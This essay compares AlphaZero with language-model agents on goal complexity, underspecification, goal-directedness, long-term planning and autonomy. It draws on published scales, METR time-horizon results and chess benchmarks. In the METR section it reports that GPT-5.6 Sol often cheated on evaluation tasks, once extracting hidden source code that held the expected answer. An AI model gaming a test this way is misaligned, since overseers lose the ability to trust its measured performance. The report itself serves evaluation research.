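Small changes of wording can change a score. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), an early edition of the public catalogue of agents, rewords Chan and colleagues' definition of directness of impact so that it depends on whether a system's actions "can affect the world" with little or no human mediation. The scheduling assistant that saves its invitations as drafts scores low under Chan and colleagues' wording, because a person approves everything before it has any effect. Under the Index's wording, one could argue for a high score, because the assistant has a working email tool and only a setting stops it from sending the invitations. The Index also replaces "designed/trained" with "can"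 in its definition of planning, so a system that plans well without being trained to do so would qualify more easily.

Published ratings also sometimes mix questions of use and capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 with tools E.3 for efficacy because it acts mainly through people but can affect the world more directly through other software. The first reason is about use, and the second is about capability.

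The most workable choice is to score what a system can do with the tools and permissions it has at the time of scoring. A score based only on use would depend on which tasks people happened to give the system, and a capability score that ignored permissions would treat the two scheduling assistants as the same product. Safety assessors have good reason to add a second score with the approval step removed, because an administrator could switch that step off in seconds.

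### A template for describing the system

Six entries are enough to specify which system gets the score. The table lists them for AlphaZero as a chess player and for the scheduling assistant that sends its own invitations.

| Entry | AlphaZero | Scheduling assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Trained chess network with search; thinking time per move | Exact model, provider, reasoning setting and scaffold |
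| Date | December 2017 | Day of the assessment |
| Tools | The rules of chess, for looking ahead | Email, calendar, code execution |
| Permissions | Any legal move | May send invitations without approval; the software blocks other emails |
| Human roles | People start the games and handle technical problems | The customer sets the requirements; the company can shut the assistant down |
| Does training count? | No, unless the axis concerns how the system learned | No, but anything it remembers between sessions does |

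The description includes the date because a model can change while its name stays the same. The hosting company Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model on the day that version was released, but kept the name that customers' software used. Kapoor and colleagues point out that tests from before and after the switch appear to cover the same model but are not comparable. The reasoning setting belongs in the description too, although its effect is hard to predict. In 21 of their 36 comparisons, a higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy.

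A comparison between the two kinds of system should use matching parts of each. AlphaZero's network with its search is the closest counterpart to a language model with its scaffold, because each is the smallest unit that can carry out a task from start to finish. Comparing AlphaZero's whole training process with a single chatbot session, or a bare chess network with a fully equipped assistant, would decide much of the result in advance.

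A description like this also helps with the question of when one agent becomes a different agent, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise and leave open. They stress that the profile of the same underlying model can "vary hugely" with its environment and tools. In their view, better reasoning can raise both autonomy and goal complexity, and memory can raise goal complexity by letting an agent carry out long-lasting plans. They also expect efficacy to jump when a service with hundreds of millions of users adopts an agent, although their efficacy levels do not account for the number of users. They favour regular reappraisal of each deployment. A change to any entry in the template is a good reason to check the scores again, and a new tool or a removed approval step is a reason to do so before the agent goes back into service.

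## Scoring the complexity, specification and pursuit of goals

AlphaZero has a single goal, winning the game, which its developers specified exactly. A language-model agent gets a new goal with every request, often in one vague sentence. Scoring the two systems on their goals means judging how complex the goals are, how much people leave unspecified, and how consistently each system pursues them.

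### Levels of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain goal complexity with everyday examples. Turning off a light is easier than finding a suitable life partner or choosing the right interest rate for a country. Their scale has six levels:

| Level | What the system does or can do |
|---|---|
| GC.0: none | Pursues no goal, so it is not an agent |
| GC.1: minimal | Pursue a single goal fairly directly |
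| GC.2: low | Pursue a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| GC.3: intermediate | Break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly |
| GC.4: high | Break a complex goal into many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves, and balance and sequence them |
| GC.5: unbounded | All of the above, and also generate its own goals without limit and interpret underspecified objectives |

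AlphaGo is rated GC.2. It has one goal, to maximise its probability of winning, which takes a complex sequence of moves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is rated GC.4 because it reasons better than ChatGPT-3.5, can coordinate several objectives and can carry out longer sequences of actions.

AlphaGo's level is low because it never has to trade winning off against anything else, not because it plays only one game. Waymo's car only drives, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at GC.4 because it has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort.

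AlphaZero scores GC.2 because it pursues the same kind of goal as AlphaGo. GC.3 matches what a spectator sees, since chess players break a game into subgoals and AlphaZero may appear to do so too, but GC.2 better describes how the program works. Its search never sets capturing the opponent's queen as a target. It compares moves by how the game is likely to end, and taking a queen matters only if it makes a win more likely. GC.3 is still defensible on Dung's view that a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps people to predict, understand or control what the system does. Dung gives the example of a chess program with the goal of capturing the opponent's queen, and AlphaZero plausibly has subgoals in this sense.

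The levels for language models can also be disputed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3, the level for systems that can break a goal into subgoals, but they also say it lacks the reasoning needed to break sufficiently complex requests into subtasks. The GC.4 rating for Claude 3.5 with tools is easier to defend, because a scaffold lets the model write, follow and revise a plan that a scorer can read. Still, the rating is based on a description of what Claude can do, with no measurement of how often its plans succeed.

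A language-model agent that can interpret vague requests meets part of GC.5. The rest of that level is much more demanding, and nothing in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of Claude suggests that it generates its own goals without limit. GC.4 is therefore a reasonable score for a well-equipped language-model agent, two levels above AlphaZero's.

### Difficulty and range of goals

The gap looks different under Shavit and colleagues' definition of goal complexity, which covers both how hard the goals are for a human and how wide their range is.

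AlphaZero scores very high on difficulty, but the scorer has to name the opponent because difficulty depends on it. Many people can beat a beginner at chess, but beating Stockfish, as AlphaZero did, is beyond any human player. Shavit and colleagues add that a goal may include target levels of reliability, speed and safety, so playing 100 games against Stockfish without a loss is a harder goal than winning one of them.

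AlphaZero scores very low on range. Users can't instruct the trained chess system to aim for a draw, let a child win or explain its last move. It can start from any legal position, but it always pursues the same goal.

A language-model agent scores very high on range, since people can give it any goal they can put into words and its tools allow. Its score on difficulty depends much more on the agent and the task. Ordering ingredients for a cake is easy for almost any adult. Some of the agents tested by Kapoor and colleagues reproduced the results of a computational research paper, which requires training and a good deal of work from a person.

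Shavit and colleagues don't explain how to weigh difficulty against range. In their example, a system that answers questions about programming and law scores higher on difficulty than one that only sorts questions, and its range is at least as wide, so the example doesn't show how to score a system that is very high on one and very low on the other. Averaging the two would give AlphaZero a middling score that describes neither, so it makes more sense to report them separately, as "very high difficulty, very low range".

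### Testing the levels against computational complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest in their footnotes that computational complexity theory could underpin their levels. This branch of computer science classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows as the problems get bigger. Three of its classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². Sorting a list is an example.
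- NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding a solution may take far longer. Every problem in P is also in NP.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps may grow like 2ⁿ. It includes everything in P and NP.

The difference between polynomial and exponential growth is enormous. If n is 50, n² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is more than a quadrillion.

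Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link GC.1 to the complexity class P, GC.3 and GC.4 to NP, and GC.5 to problems outside the usual classes, such as those no algorithm can solve. They don't name a class for GC.2, which is AlphaGo's level.

Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size, so mathematicians have to generalise chess and Go to boards of any size before they can classify them. The problem is then to decide whether a player can force a win from a given position. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete for generalised chess, and J. M. Robson proved the same for generalised Go in 1983. EXPTIME-complete problems are among the hardest in EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them.

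These results depend on the rules. Robson's proof assumes Japanese ko rules, which stop a player from immediately restoring the previous position but allow longer cycles. The chess result assumes that games can become extremely long, with no equivalent of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. When the rules limit games to a polynomial number of moves, the same kind of problem is often PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. AlphaZero's makers capped the length of its games, so the PSPACE-complete case may be the closer match. Such a problem is still at least as hard as any in NP.

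Taken literally, the footnotes contradict the published rating, because they would place AlphaGo at GC.4 or higher. Generalised Go is at least as hard as the NP problems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel associate with GC.4. They also associate GC.4 with "sophisticated game-theoretic considerations", which a two-player game certainly involves.

However, AlphaGo plays on a board of fixed size. Ordinary chess and Go have a finite number of positions, so in principle one table could hold the right answer for each. Looking up an answer in a fixed table counts as polynomial time, even if the table would be impossible to build. The real games would therefore technically belong in P, at GC.1. The method gives AlphaGo either one of the highest levels or the lowest level for an agent, depending on whether board size is allowed to grow or treated as fixed.

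A test of language models shows the same weakness in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to divide blocks into two towers of heights as similar as possible. This problem is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest in NP. But the test used at most five blocks, and there are only 15 ways to divide five blocks between two towers, few enough to check by hand.

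AlphaZero doesn't solve chess in the complexity theorists' sense, because it finds very strong moves without proving that they are the best. Most requests to a language-model agent have no complexity class, because nobody has defined the "size" of a task like planning a birthday party.

Besides complexity classes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring a goal's complexity by the number of choices along the way, the number of objectives that a system must balance, or the length of the shortest possible description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it. The table applies these measures, along with Shavit and colleagues' measure of how difficult a goal would be for a human, to winning at Go and to the request for help with baking "a good chocolate cake tonight".

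| Measure | Winning at Go | The chocolate-cake request |
|---|---|---|
| Possible paths | More than there are atoms in the universe | Far fewer sensible ones |
| Objectives to balance | One | Several, such as taste, price and delivery time |
| Shortest full description | Short: the rules and the winning condition | Long, because "good" depends on the user |
| Complexity class | EXPTIME-complete when generalised, under Japanese ko rules | None defined |
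| Difficulty for a human | Extreme against the best players | Low |

Go is more complex by the first and last measures, and the cake by the second and third. GC.2 is a sensible score for AlphaGo and AlphaZero if "low complexity" refers to the structure of the goal. This reading also suits the scale's purpose of showing how hard a system is to check, since anyone who knows the rules can tell whether AlphaZero has won, while checking whether an agent chose a good cake takes more judgement.

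The GC.2 label can still mislead. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite AlphaGo's superhuman play as an example of the performance that goal complexity can make possible, which is odd for a system at that level. A score sheet should list the difficulty of the goal next to its complexity level.

### Underspecified means and underspecified ends

People leave the means underspecified when they don't explain how to reach a goal, and the ends underspecified when they don't fully explain what would count as reaching it. The user who requests a cake does both, because they haven't named a shop (means) or explained what makes a cake good (ends).

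Chan and colleagues define underspecification only for the means of reaching a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale covers underspecified ends, but only at GC.5, where a system must also meet every other requirement of that level. A language-model agent that interprets vague requests well but can't generate its own goals without limit therefore gets no credit for interpreting them. Scoring means and ends separately would give it that credit.

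AlphaZero scores very high on means, because it learned for itself which positions are good and which plans succeed. An older chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions scores lower, because its programmers specified much of what good play looks like. AlphaGo falls in between, because its training included human games, which were a kind of instruction by example.

AlphaZero scores zero because it does not have to work out what its goal is. Its developers fixed what counts as a win, and the program has no input through which someone could give it a vaguer goal.

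A language-model agent can also score high on means, but the score depends on the scaffold. Some developers let the model choose its tools and steps, while others make it follow a fixed sequence and fill in only the details. The second kind of agent would score much lower even if it used the same model.

It is hard to say whether AlphaZero or a free-ranging language-model agent deserves the higher score on means. AlphaZero had less human guidance, since a language model learns from huge amounts of human writing, including plenty of instructions for baking cakes. But AlphaZero always chooses from a list of legal moves and is given the rules that determine exactly what each one does to the board, while the language-model agent may have to find out which shops exist, whether they deliver and what to do if an order fails. Chan and colleagues provide no levels that could settle this, so both systems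 get "high".

Only the language-model agent scores above zero on ends, because it has to infer what the user meant, including limits the user didn't think to mention. The assistant in Shavit and colleagues' cheesecake example successfully bought a plane ticket but failed to understand that the user wanted ingredients from nearby at an ordinary price.

| System | Means left to the system | Ends left to the system |
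|---|---|---|
| Chess program with hand-written judgement | Some | None |
| AlphaZero | Nearly all | None |
| Language-model agent with a fixed sequence of steps | Few | Some |
| Language-model agent that chooses its own steps | Most | Many |

The table shows what people leave unspecified, but a high score also requires the system to handle those gaps well. An agent that guesses wrongly about a vague request hasn't accomplished the goal. Shavit and colleagues think a personal assistant would serve its users better if it asked clarifying questions at well-chosen moments. But Everitt and colleagues cite research from 2023 to 2025 in which language models failed to ask such questions. Newer models may do better, and a scaffold can prompt an agent to check with the user before it acts.

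A question to the user shouldn't automatically lower an agent's score. Asking about allergies before ordering a cake shows that the agent has recognised what the request left out, which is most of the skill in handling an underspecified goal. But if the agent asks for the brand of flour, the size of the eggs and the colour of the box, it is leaving the user to make decisions it should make itself.

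The boundary between means and ends isn't always sharp, as Chan and colleagues' automatic literature review shows. Searching for papers is clearly a means, but deciding which ones are relevant also belongs to the ends, because it partly determines what a finished review should contain. This ambiguity doesn't arise with AlphaZero, because none of its choices can change what counts as a win.

A practical test of ends would start with a fully detailed request and remove one detail at a time. The people who wrote the original request would then judge whether they would accept each result. The cake and cheesecake examples are invented, so they can't show how often real agents guess correctly. An agent's score on ends should be provisional until someone runs such a test on it.

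### Goal-directedness

AlphaZero scores about as high as a system can on goal-directedness, which Chan and colleagues describe as acting as if built for a particular quantifiable objective. The objective of winning predicts its behaviour better than even a similar one, such as winning at Go by as many points as possible. A player trying to maximise its margin would take extra territory when already winning, but AlphaZero's training counted a win by one point and a win by fifty equally.

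Dung distinguishes two ways a system can pursue a goal. In habitual control, the system has learned which actions tend to work in which situations. In goal-directed control, it represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, then chooses the action with the highest expected value. Dung counts only goal-directed control as a high level of goal-directedness. AlphaZero's search fits this description well because it compares moves by the positions they lead to. Without the search, the network plays whichever move it rates most probable, which is much closer to habitual control. Removing the search would therefore lower AlphaZero's score on Dung's dimension but leave its goal at GC.2.

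Language models are harder to score because it isn't obvious which objective to use. Dung suggests text prediction for the underlying models, but that doesn't help much in predicting what a shopping assistant will do next. For an agent, the natural objective is the goal in the user's request. Two groups of researchers have tested how well language-model agents pursue such goals.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes one step at a time, given the whole maze as text. The main test compared the model's steps with the best possible ones in 300 mazes of different sizes and wall densities, with ten attempts at each. The model chose optimal steps less often as the mazes became larger and denser. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal produced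 no statistically significant change in performance, so the model didn't seem to depend on accidental features of the layout.

Some of the mazes also contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal steps went towards the key. In another maze with two equally short paths, it took the path with a useless key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts with the key present, compared with 75.5% without it. With about 100 attempts in each condition, that difference is around four attempts and could easily be due to chance. The model's attraction to the key is better supported, because it appeared in both kinds of maze.

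Under Chan and colleagues' definition, a system that wanders towards a useless key is a little less goal-directed, because it acts less as if it had been trained only to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model with probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. They recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans covering several steps. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. This is some evidence for the more demanding kind of goal-directedness in Dung's account, but it doesn't establish that the model used the information to choose its moves.

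Measuring performance against the best possible steps has a weakness that Arghal and colleagues acknowledge. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, even if it is pursuing the goal as well as it can. Everitt and colleagues designed their tests around this problem. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

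GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the system's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from random actions, and R* is the average score that the system would get if it fully used its relevant capabilities. A GD of 1 means full goal-directedness and 0 means that the system does no better than chance. Suppose that random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, that an agent's measured abilities should allow 17 cm, and that its towers actually average 16.5 cm. Its GD is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

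To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement contained random error, so a reliable estimate required several. A separate test recorded how accurately the same model estimated the height of one block when that was its only task. Simulations then predicted how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the tower task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers, and building towers despite random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

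Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took too few measurements, although they could estimate heights reasonably well when that was their only task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it might have been chance. Prompts that tried to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

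These results probably don't describe the best current agents. Everitt and colleagues left out the reasoning models of the time because those models frequently made up the environment's responses. They also excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. If some of those runs failed because the model had lost track of its goal, the published scores are too high.

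Neither group tested a game agent, so the comparison with AlphaZero relies on how AlphaZero works. It searches for as long as its settings allow and has no other task. It should score close to 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure, although partly because it has so few ways to underuse its abilities. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, AlphaZero rates "very high" and a language-model agent rates "moderate to high", depending on the model and task.

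A lower score here can be good. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require partial goal-directedness. For example, it is fine to make money, but not by fraud. An agent that could commit fraud but chose not to would score below 1 on a test that counted only the money it made.

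## Scoring long-term planning

Whether AlphaZero or a language-model agent is the better long-term planner depends on how we measure the length of a plan. AlphaZero examines thousands of possible continuations before each move. A language-model agent may consider only a few options at each step, but it can finish a software project that would take a person days.

Chan and colleagues' definition of long-term planning covers linked decisions "and/or" long-range predictions, so a system can score on either. A climate model that predicts decades ahead but makes no decisions would get some credit. They don't specify a unit for "long", so a scorer could count dependent decisions, measure how far the system looks ahead before it acts, or use the working time a person would need for the same task.

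### How AlphaZero looks ahead

AlphaZero's search builds a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and the opponent's replies branch off from there. The tree is far too big to explore fully, so the program adds one position at a time:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated.
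2. Evaluation: the network gives this position a value and gives each legal move a probability. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result as the value.
3. Backing up: the program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path. It reverses the sign for the opponent's moves, because what is good for one side is bad for the other.
4. Choice of move: after many repetitions of the first three steps, the program plays the move from the root that it has tried most often.

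The score in the selection step is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value of the continuations that began with move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position. Q(a) favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The factor c sets the balance between them, and in AlphaZero it rises slowly as the search goes on.

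Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, c stays at 1, untried moves start with an average of 0, and N starts at 1 to count the network's first evaluation of the position. All values are from the point of view of the player to move at the root.

| Continuation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | New position | Value |
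|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | After A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | After B | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.17 | After B and one reply | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | After B and another reply | +0.6 |

The search tries A first because the network rates it most probable, but the resulting position looks bad. B then has the highest score, so the search tries it next, and the following two continuations examine the opponent's replies to B. B ends with three visits and an average of 0.4, while A has one visit and C has none, so the program plays B. With more continuations, the search would concentrate on the opponent's best reply, and B's average would move towards that reply's value.

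AlphaZero's tree search is planning in Chan and colleagues' sense, because the value of each move depends on later moves by both sides. But AlphaZero searches again after each reply from the opponent instead of committing to a plan, keeping only the part of the tree that follows from the moves played.

Silver and colleagues published a longer test of AlphaZero against Stockfish in *Science* in 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It searched about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, both slightly fewer than in the 2017 preprint. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

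AlphaZero searches 60,000 positions per second, or about 11 million in three minutes. But Stockfish searched a thousand times as many and still lost the match, so the number of positions is a poor measure of planning. Search depth has a similar weakness, since a program can look 30 moves ahead along lines that no sensible opponent would play. A score for look-ahead should account for how well the system chooses and judges the positions it examines.

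### How language-model agents plan

Most language-model agents have no search tree and write their plans as text. For example, a user might ask an agent why an online shop charges some customers twice. The model first writes some possible causes and then a task list: reproduce the fault, read the payment code, fix the error, run the tests. The scaffold includes this list in the text that the model reads at every later step. If the tests show that the payment code is fine and the fault lies in the confirmation page, the model rewrites the rest of the list.

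The list connects early decisions with later ones, much as the retained part of the tree does for AlphaZero. On a long job, the record of past steps may become too long for the model to read at once, so some scaffolds store notes in files or replace old steps with a summary. If a summary leaves out the reason for an early decision, the model may later reverse that decision without good cause.

A language model has no set of rules for the shop's code, so it has to predict what a change will do, and often the only way to check is to make the change. This carries little risk in a test copy of the shop, but much more when the step is a refund or an email to customers, which the agent can't take back. A language-model agent therefore tends to plan roughly, act, and revise, whereas AlphaZero can try out bad moves in simulation before it plays a move on the board.

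### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can manage come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

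log(p / (1 − p)) = b · (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p is the agent's chance of completing it, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours completes 80% of four-hour tasks.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because people could work on them in parallel. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the previous attempts. This is close to Chan and colleagues' idea of decisions that depend on one another.

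METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours and notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated so often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

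| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. The usual rule makes the most sense for scoring planning, since an agent that finds the answer key has avoided the long task.

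In November 2026, METR published new measurements that added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That puts the task length for the best agents well above 16 hours, though the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

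### What a long horizon measures

A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean better planning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Greater reliability can lengthen the horizon even if an agent plans no further ahead than before. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and can't recover from an error will finish a 69-step task about half the time. If it gets 99.9% right, it will finish a task of about 690 steps equally often.

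The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the tasks hardly became more difficult for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

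Agents do considerably worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those needing four to eight hours, up from 13%. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of infrastructure code.

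Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon further. The investor and writer Ramez Naam, a prominent critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. From company data, he estimates 80% horizons of only about 9 minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and such adjustments leave a lot of room for error. Still, "at least 16 hours" is far longer than the jobs an office can safely hand over.

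METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. Planning is especially hard to learn in work like this because it may take months to find out whether an early choice was good.

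Written reasoning seems to account for much of the horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, far below a working week, when it has to answer without chain of thought (CoT). The tasks differ from METR's, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what reasoning adds. AlphaZero's network without its search is a natural comparison because both tests remove most of the deliberation before an action.

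### A chess game in human hours

A common time limit for classical chess gives each player 90 minutes for the first 40 moves, another 30 minutes for the rest, and 30 extra seconds per move. In a 60-move game, each player has up to two and a half hours, so the game can last five hours. This would put a game of chess at several hours on METR's scale, below the 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

Human completion time is less informative for chess because players use whatever time the rules allow. The same two people could finish a game in ten minutes or play it by post for a year, and AlphaZero would be doing the same kind of task in each case. In METR's software tasks, people work as quickly as they can, so the time they take depends more on the work itself.

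The choice of opponent also affects whether METR's method is useful here. The method requires completion times from people who have done the task, and nobody can provide one for beating Stockfish. Many people could provide times for beating an amateur, but AlphaZero would win nearly every game, so the games would show little about its limits.

AlphaZero's success rate depends on whether draws count as successes. It won 15.5% of its 1,000 games against Stockfish, well short of the 50% threshold, but won or drew 99.4% of them. Measuring a time horizon also requires a range of tasks from easy to hard, and chess against Stockfish is a single task. "Several hours" therefore reasonably describes the length of a classical game, but not AlphaZero's time horizon.

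### Language models at the chessboard

Having language models play chess comes closer to a shared test. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) gave more than 50 models three tools to show the board, list the legal moves and make a move. Each model first played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random.

Most of the models couldn't reliably beat it. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 71.9% by failing to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly giving invalid moves. Qwen2.5-Max followed the instructions perfectly but drew 29 of its 30 games, nearly all of which ran close to the limit of 100 moves per side. It played legal moves but couldn't organise them into a checkmate, which is a clear failure of planning.

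Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer, did much better, winning 45.4% of their games on average. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at the medium reasoning setting. More reasoning also reduced blunders, which are moves that cut a player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The share of turns on which o4-mini blundered fell from 11.2% at the low setting to 4.2% at the medium setting.

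Kolasani and colleagues then matched some of the best models against a chess engine with adjustable strength. o3 at its low setting did best, with an Elo rating of about 758 on a scale based on chess.com. This is slightly above the average player there and far below master level. A player with that rating would expect to score about 3% against the strongest engine setting in the test, rated 1,375, and AlphaZero would beat that setting essentially every time.

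These models date from 2025, and newer ones may play much better. The test also started a new conversation for every move, so a model couldn't carry a written plan through the game. A strong player can find a good move from the board alone, so this is less of a handicap than it sounds.

Lack of training may explain part of the weakness. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, specifically on chess, and it performed nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. An agent allowed to run a chess engine could play better than any human, but the engine would be doing the looking ahead.

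### Scores under each reading

AlphaZero scores higher than a language-model agent on look-ahead. It compares a huge number of possible move sequences, computes exactly which position each one leads to, and beats any language model at the games it plays, the one setting where both have to plan against an opponent. A fair score is "very high" for AlphaZero and "moderate" for a language-model agent, which makes fewer and less certain forecasts.

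Language-model agents score higher than game agents when tasks are measured by human working time, at least in software. The best of them succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a day or more, while a game of chess lasts a few hours at most under ordinary time limits. This lead is recent, since METR puts the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The lead also shrinks or disappears if the scorer requires 80% success on everyday work.

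Both systems should score "high" on the number of dependent decisions they make, and counting those decisions doesn't clearly rank one above the other. AlphaZero makes dozens of linked decisions in a chess game and often more than a hundred in Go. A language-model agent may take hundreds of steps on a long task, but the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a step. METR notes that agents often write code in one go that a person would build up gradually, so a more capable agent could take fewer steps and score lower.

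Chan and colleagues define long-term planning by what a system is "designed/trained" to do, which favours AlphaZero because its training and search both centre on how the game will end. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, but developers now also train them on long tasks with checkable results, so they fit the definition better than the models of 2023 did. A scorer with room for only one entry should choose human working time to show how large a project people could delegate, or look-ahead to describe how the system makes decisions.

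## Scoring autonomy and direct effect on the world

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy, or how independently a system works, separately from efficacy, or how much it affects the world. A system can be high on one and low on the other. AlphaZero can play a chess game that lasts for hours without any help, but winning changes nothing outside the game. A language-model agent may have to ask for permission every minute, and one of the actions it asks about might delete a company's records. Both of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for AlphaGo are open to challenge.

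### The autonomy levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the levels of driving automation published by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). The principal in the table is the person or group in charge of the system.

| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1: restricted | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
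| A.2: partial | Carries out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4: high | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5: full | Performs all tasks | Nothing |

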